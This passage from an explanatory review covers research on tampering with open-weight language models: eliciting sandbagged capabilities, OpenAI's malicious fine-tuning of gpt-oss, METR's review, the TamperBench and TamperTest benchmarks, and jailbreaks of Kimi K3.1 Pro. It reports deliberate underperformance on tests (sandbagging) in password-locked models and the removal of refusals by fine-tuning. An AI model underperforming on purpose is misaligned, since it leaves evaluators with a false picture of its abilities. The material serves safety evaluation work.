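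On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model. *Activation steering*, which pushes the activations in a chosen direction while the model runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the models that used circuit breaking. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it, which agrees with Casper. Their multiple-choice result also shows that tampering does not always beat prompting, since steering is a form of tampering and an evaluator who relied on it would have underestimated these models.

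*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) revisited the failure of steering. With a different operation on the activations and a better choice of where to apply it, steering matched fine-tuning on password-locked models. The earlier failure came at least partly from the technique, so a failed tampering attack, like a failed prompt search, does not prove that a capability is absent. However, the change that worked on models prompted to underperform did not transfer to models fine-tuned to underperform, or vice versa.

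Fine-tuning can also fail if the evaluator picks the wrong training examples. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate underperformance on tests using password-locked versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every underperforming model. Training on tasks where the models were not underperforming did not work, nor did training them not to refuse. The successful method sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a gain did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. Taylor and colleagues add that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that deliberately underperform without having been explicitly trained to.

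*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* reports a similar dependence in unlearned models. Fine-tuning tended to need fewer examples to restore the knowledge when the examples had the same format as the unlearning data, such as quiz questions or scientific papers. An outside evaluator may not know that format, so a safety case for a closed model would need fine-tuning on several kinds of data, including correct demonstrations of the dangerous task. For the most serious risks, those demonstrations may be hard to write and hazardous to keep.

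## Tampering tests on open-weight models since the paper

OpenAI reported tampering tests when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models on August 5, 2025, which Meta had not done when it released Llama 2 and Llama 3. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests and cites Che and colleagues among the earlier work on removing refusals.

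### What OpenAI tried on gpt-oss

The researchers worked with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, and called their method *malicious fine-tuning*. The first of its two parts removed the model's refusals through extra reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

In the second part, the team tried to make the model more skilled. For biology, they trained it to research questions with a web browser and gave it specialist data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system.

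Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

Che and colleagues' 16-step fine-tuning runs were meant to recover knowledge that a model already had, whereas OpenAI's researchers deliberately added new knowledge. For a decision about releasing weights, it makes little difference whether an attacker recovers an ability or adds it. But a gain from training as extensive as OpenAI's is weak evidence about what prompts could bring out of the unmodified model, which may never have had the ability.

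The biology results show that refusals can hide much of what a model can do. The release version scored zero on long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using the browser.

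Removing refusals and adding browsing did not help much in cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused the tasks and browsing rarely turned up anything useful. Training on the challenges raised scores on professional-level ones by less than the margin of error, and no model could complete a simulated network attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or misusing tools, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

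OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged below "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, High means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two performed about equally on average. In cybersecurity, o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss.

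According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release the original model.

They also argue that the release would add little to what people could already do with open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. OpenAI did not fine-tune those other models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could do with them. But the researchers warn that if each release is justified this way, a series of small increases in capability could eventually reach a dangerous level.

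The study may not have measured the "worst-case" risks in its title. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple, and that further training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have raised scores more.

The study also used a modified model to stand in for prompts that nobody had tried, much as Che and colleagues propose. For the biology comparison, the researchers used a version of o3 trained not to refuse instead of the public one, and treated it as an "upper-bound proxy" for what attackers could get through jailbreaks. OpenAI assumed that this substitution was conservative and did not test it. The experiments with private prompt attacks suggest that it often would be, but not always.

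### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside parties to comment on the method: the computer scientist Daniel Kang, SecureBio and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR published an account of its review in October 2025.

METR's review did not assess the model as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the elicitation or the evaluations, and could be carried out within 14 business days. The early results METR saw came from applying the method to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve the published account. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to an unpublished draft, but METR says its conclusions did not change.

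METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It reports that OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on additional evaluations, one of three requests for other information, and none on mitigations. In the model card, which gives only combined figures for all the reviewers, OpenAI says it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 urgent ones.

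One disputed recommendation may explain the difference between eight and nine. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI lists this as implemented, but METR considers it only partially addressed. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

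The study reports scores in detail, but a reader can't work out how much higher they would have had to be for OpenAI to reach a different conclusion. This is a serious gap in the published evidence. The margin may have been small. o3 had already exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, so the fourth, a protocol-debugging test called ProtocolQA, seemed especially important to METR. Several of METR's recommendations concerned that test, and in response OpenAI corrected a version that had overestimated performance and added more training data on debugging protocols.

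METR also points out a case that OpenAI's assumptions left out. A biology start-up with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights, which someone with far less money could then download.

### How long safeguards last

Even with its gaps, the gpt-oss study was unusual. In their March 2026 survey of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before its release. Four of the survey's 22 authors had also worked on the tampering paper, so the survey is not an independent endorsement of the approach.

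The survey examined the documentation for ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3. The documentation for six described some safety-related selection of training data. Only gpt-oss came with tampering tests, and none of the developers mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may have taken such measures without documenting them.

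Casper and colleagues are sceptical of the proposed defences. Papers introducing a new defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. When other teams attack the same defences, the best results Casper and colleagues know of show them withstanding only around several hundred steps.

The discrepancy arises partly because fine-tuning has many settings, including the length of training, the size of each update and the choice of examples. A defence can hold against one combination and fail against another, and its inventors may not have tried the one that breaks it. Researchers also disagree on whether to measure an attack in steps, tokens, computing power or human effort, and these measures may not give the same ranking. Casper and colleagues worry that, without common tests, developers could add superficial safeguards that do well on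 whichever evaluation they choose to report.

Resisting a large number of fine-tuning steps may not mean much in practice. Several thousand steps can take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence that withstands ten times as many steps as its predecessor might still delay an attacker by less than an hour. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether anyone can make models resistant enough to be a real obstacle, or whether finding suitable training data would slow attackers down more.

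Filtering the *pretraining* data, the text from which a model first learns, has produced better results, notably in the *Deep Ignorance* models. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model but also removed many harmless documents.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general abilities but had no such reduction in biology text. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving some datasets is much milder than removing a subject. But it does show that a developer's report of filtering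 is little help in predicting how well a model will resist tampering.

Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering works for whole scientific domains but not for behaviours such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests. They leave open whether it can separate skills as closely related as attacking and defending computer systems. A model that has never learned a subject can still answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook or scientific paper.

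### TamperBench and the problem of broken models

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench* to provide the common tests that the field lacked. They ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to eight billion parameters. Six attacks used harmful fine-tuning, two used benign fine-tuning, and one perturbed the embeddings. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained with defences.

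The researchers ran an automated search, with 40 attempts for each pairing of model and attack, to find the most effective settings rather than judge a model by one arbitrary choice. They scored the answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, the grader that Che and colleagues had used in their refusal experiment. Scores range from 0, for no harmful help, to 1, for full compliance with a specific and convincing answer.

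Fine-tuning can damage a model, so when Hossain and colleagues searched for the attacks with the highest harmfulness scores, they counted only those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10% of its original value. Qwen3-8B originally answered 59% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so it had to stay above roughly 53%. When the researchers removed this limit and looked only for harmfulness, full fine-tuning left the model at 18%. It appeared very willing to help with harmful requests, but it had lost most of the ability that would make its help dangerous.

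The 2025 unlearning experiment was less exposed to this problem than tests that grade compliance, because it measured success by correct answers to biology questions. An attack that badly damaged the model would have pushed its score back towards chance.

Even with the cap, every one of the 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective attack on 14 of them was harmful fine-tuning with jailbreaks built into the training examples, which averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 with full fine-tuning and 0.81 with LoRA. Size alone did not protect the models, since in smaller trials LoRA raised the score to 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

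These results extend several of Che and colleagues' findings on refusal training beyond a single Llama model. Harmful fine-tuning also defeated safeguards in the Qwen and Mistral families, and benign fine-tuning weakened them, though much less. On undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score was 0.35 after benign attacks and 0.85 after malicious ones. Embedding attacks had comparatively mild effects on models with seven or eight billion parameters.

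TAR again appeared to resist tampering, but it made the model much less capable. It lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12. Before any attack, the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended one. Hossain and colleagues traced eight percentage points of this loss to answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

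The researchers also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. The results depended heavily on the strength of the attack. Against a deliberately weakened form of LoRA fine-tuning, a well-tuned version of the Booster defence cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, the score reached at least 0.82 with every defence in the same comparison. Reporting only the weak attack could therefore have made Booster look successful.

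Patterns in one model family did not always hold in another. After tampering, Qwen3 models with post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant) were somewhat less harmful than those without it. Instruction-tuned Llama models were slightly more harmful than their base versions, apparently because they wrote better answers once they complied. This supports Che and colleagues' warning against generalising from Llama alone.

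TamperBench does not settle the paper's other claim, that the success of tampering attacks can predict the success of prompt attacks, because all nine of its attacks are tampering attacks. It also concentrates on refusal, so the evidence on unlearning still comes mainly from the earlier studies.

### Measuring resistance over time

Most tests compare a model before and after an attack, which hides how quickly its safeguards failed. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. At each point *t* they multiplied two numbers, safety and capability, and then added up the products over the whole run:

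TRI = ∫ Safety(*t*) · Capability(*t*) d*t*

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral. Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. Because the formula multiplies safety by capability, a safe but useless model can't score high.

TAR came last, with a TRI of 0.145. Its average safety over the run was 0.917 and its average capability only 0.144. Guessing would give a safety score of about 0.75, so a model that gets almost 92% of the questions wrong is probably failing to give usable answers.

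The top of the ranking is harder to interpret. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 came second with 0.334, although neither had a special defence against tampering. A small model may do well on this measure because it knows little biology to begin with. Llama 3 with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, against 0.316 for an undefended model from the slightly newer Llama 3.1 series. With only 100 questions per benchmark, that difference of 0.005 is too small to support Dahlgren and Muhamed's claim that the defended model outperforms the undefended one.

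### Open-weight releases in late 2026

Developers have meanwhile released much stronger open-weight models. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the weights by November 4. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company had removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability. The week before, China had proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware.

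This is data filtering in the area where Casper and colleagues were least sure it works. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss offer little reassurance, since that model failed at hacking mostly because it was a weak agent in general. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far better at programming. It scored 77.9% on the software-engineering benchmark DeepSWE, ahead of the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in a comparison that Amazon (2026) published with its own open-weight model, Ergo. An attacker would start with those skills and need to add only the missing hacking knowledge. Fine-tuning the model on cybersecurity tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would directly test how hard that is.

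Kimi's refusals were easier to get past. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but a text-based attack raised this to as much as 99.4%. Attackers therefore have little need to fine-tune the refusals away, and a tampering test would be more informative about the abilities Moonshot tried to leave out than about the refusals.

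Government testers have examined the Kimi series as well. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart of the previous model. It includes a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. If testers run such a benchmark only on the released weights, the score is a lower bound on what the model could do, since users can train it further.

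Many users will fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary reasons. In its December 2026 announcement of Ergo, Amazon promotes open weights partly because customers can adapt the model with their own data. Such benign fine-tuning weakened safeguards in Hossain and colleagues' tests, so testing for accidental tampering is as relevant to such a release as testing for deliberate misuse.
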